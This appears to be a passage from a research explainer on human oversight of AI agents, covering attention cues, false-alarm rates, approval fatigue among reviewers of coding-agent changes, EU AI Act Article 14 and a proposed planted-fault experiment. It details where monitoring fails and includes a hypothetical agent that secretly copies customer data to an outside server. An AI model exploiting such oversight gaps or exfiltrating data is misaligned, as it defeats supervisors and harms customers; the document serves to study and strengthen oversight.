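Jei and colleagues tested a tool that highlights events only when the supervisor seems to have missed them. Twenty-five students, most with military training, commanded a simulated mission in which three drones searched for threats to a convoy. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map display. If a student did not look at the relevant area within three seconds of an important event, such as the loss of a drone, the tool added a message, a colour change or a blinking box.

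Students scored better overall with the tool, but only those who started without it showed the benefit. Those who started with it scored about the same in both sessions. Jei and colleagues suggest that practice contributed to this pattern. If practice and the tool each add 6 points, students who get the tool second gain 12 points between sessions, while those who get it first lose 6 points by giving up the tool and gain 6 from practice. The result is therefore consistent with a tool that helps everyone, but also with one that helps only people who have already practised.

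The experiment leaves some doubt about how the tool worked. Students using it were not significantly faster to make their first decision after an interruption, and 88 per cent said they had not noticed the cues. The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late strikes reported, so it doesn't show how many events students missed. The tool also can't help someone who looks at an event without taking it in, because it counts any event the person has looked at as noticed.

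### False alarms and clutter

Alerts draw attention to particular actions, but most of them may be false when faults are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them faulty, and a warning system flags 90 per cent of the faults and 5 per cent of the normal actions. It produces 9 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so only about 1 alert in 57 is correct. Checking them all at one minute each would take about eight and a half hours.

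A supervisor who opens a random quarter of the alerts will find only two or three of the ten faults, although the system flagged nine. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alerts but also miss more faults. The system has a d′ of about 2.9, so if the designer raised the threshold until only 9 false alerts remained, it would flag just 4 of the 10 faults. To flag 9 faults with only 9 false alerts, it would need a d′ of about 4.4.

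Restricting alerts to the most serious actions may work better. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, including 5 of the faulty ones. With the same accuracy, the system would produce about 14 alerts, of which 4 or 5 would be correct. The supervisor would have to find the other five faults by checking the work later, which is acceptable only if those faults really are reversible and don't spread.

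Highlighting has a similar drawback. Jei and colleagues describe an experiment by Frame and colleagues in which people looked for important details in military scenes. One aid highlighted every person and vehicle, while another highlighted only the most relevant items, including less obvious ones such as weapons. People did better with the selective aid. Other studies that Jei and colleagues cite found that very conspicuous cues can annoy people or make them perform worse.

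These examples depend on the software correctly identifying the relevant items. If it can't detect a kind of fault, highlighting other items may draw attention away from that fault. An unmarked action can look safe merely because other actions are marked, so a designer should also test whether supervisors still find faults that the software doesn't flag.

### Approval fatigue

Supervisors who receive many approval requests may stop reading them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. This could be sensible when the action is reading a file but risky when it is running an unfamiliar command. When developers stepped in, they mostly corrected a misunderstood task, which is a goal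 fault, and less often stopped a risky action.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 11,429 actual reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents, made by 400 people who each reviewed several. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, and the agents' changes did not get smaller.

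Experienced reviewers' higher approval rate fits growing complacency, but the analysis did not measure how many faults reviewers missed. They may instead have learned which of an agent's changes they could safely approve. Researchers could test these explanations by planting errors in the changes. If experienced reviewers approved more good changes and still caught the planted errors, their higher approval rate would be a sign of skill.

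Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to make oversight less tiring and more effective. Their position paper includes no experiment. Most of the drawbacks in the table are inferences.

| Proposal | Intended benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent do specified things without asking | Fewer requests | Permitted actions can combine to cause harm |
| Require explicit checks before consequential actions | More attention to serious decisions | The software may misjudge which actions are consequential |
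| Review related changes together | The supervisor sees how they fit | Early changes appear later |
| Ask for the supervisor's view before showing the agent's | Less influence from the agent | Every decision takes longer |
| Plant known errors | Direct evidence of missed faults | Extra work, and someone must remove the errors |
| Require breaks and rotate supervisors | Less fatigue | The next person may not know what the agent has done |

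Reviewing an agent's actions in batches interrupts supervisors less often, but it deliberately delays when they see each action. That delay is acceptable for edits to unreleased software, but not for emails to customers. A team could batch reversible actions and hold irreversible ones for immediate review.

A supervisor who catches 7 out of 10 planted errors has a measured hit rate of 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. Ten errors are enough to detect a serious lapse but too few to rank two supervisors reliably. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often people disagree with the agent. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. For example, a supervisor who must spend a minute on each request can leave it open for a minute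 without reading it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or stop the system. The Act also calls for them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on automation. It sets no maximum display lag, minimum contrast or required hit rate.

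*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. An agent's use largely determines whether it counts as high-risk, so Article 14 may not cover a coding agent that fixes a website, but it does cover an agent that ranks job applicants.

### A test of lag and salience

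A direct experiment could vary the lag and salience of an agent's displayed actions while participants look for planted faults. Suppose the agent's task is to delete accounts unused for a year and keep a backup. The experimenters could plant three kinds of fault:

| Fault | What the experimenters plant | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent's stated goal says 90 days | The goal panel, compared with the task brief |
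| Action | The agent copies customer data to an outside server, then completes the task correctly | The action log |
| Outcome | The agent gives the right commands, but a full disk leaves the backup empty | The outcome panel |

All three kinds are necessary because a change that helps with one may harm another. A brighter action log might help people notice the copied data but distract them from the empty backup, much as the separate displays may have distracted the nuclear operators. Participants should be able to reopen the task brief at any time, as in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, so that forgetting the instructions isn't mistaken for a failure of the display.

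The action log could run 0, 10 or 30 seconds late and be either faint or prominent, which makes six versions. The goal and outcome panels would stay current. The prominent versions must brighten every line equally, because brightening only the faulty lines would turn the log into a warning system. Each participant would use all six versions, in an order that varies between people to balance the effects of practice.

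At one action every five seconds, 300 actions take 25 minutes. If each condition contains one fault of each kind, a participant is shown 18 faults among 1,800 actions in two and a half hours, preferably spread over several days. Forty participants would provide 120 faults of each kind for the faint log and 120 for the prominent one. If all reports were independent, about 93 faults in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 50 and 70 per cent. Reports from the same person are related, so this is only a rough guide to the sample size.

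| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of planted faults that participants report, separately for each kind |
| False-alarm rate | Share of normal events that participants report as faults |
| Time to detection | Time from the fault to the report, and from its appearance on the display to the report |
| Successful intervention | Share of faults that participants stop or correct before the intervention window closes |

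Measuring detection time both from when the agent acts and from when the action appears on the display would show whether lag does more than postpone the information. If a 10-second lag delays reports by exactly 10 seconds, people take as long to report a fault after it appears as they would without lag. If it delays reports by 15 seconds, the lag has also made the fault harder to recognise. The analysis must include unreported faults, because averaging only the reported ones would make detection look fast if people noticed only the obvious faults.

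The intervention window should be set so that some participants succeed and others fail. A window of 40 seconds might work for the copied data if people typically need about 18 seconds to respond. They would have 22 seconds to spare without lag but would usually be too late with a lag of 30 seconds. Researchers could measure response times in a small trial beforehand and adjust the window.

Even one fault in every hundred actions is frequent for a reliable agent, and participants would soon learn to expect more faults. To avoid this, a separate group could work through many normal actions and encounter a single fault near the end. This design would need many more people, because each would provide only one observation, but it would better match the situation of a supervisor whose agent has worked well for months.
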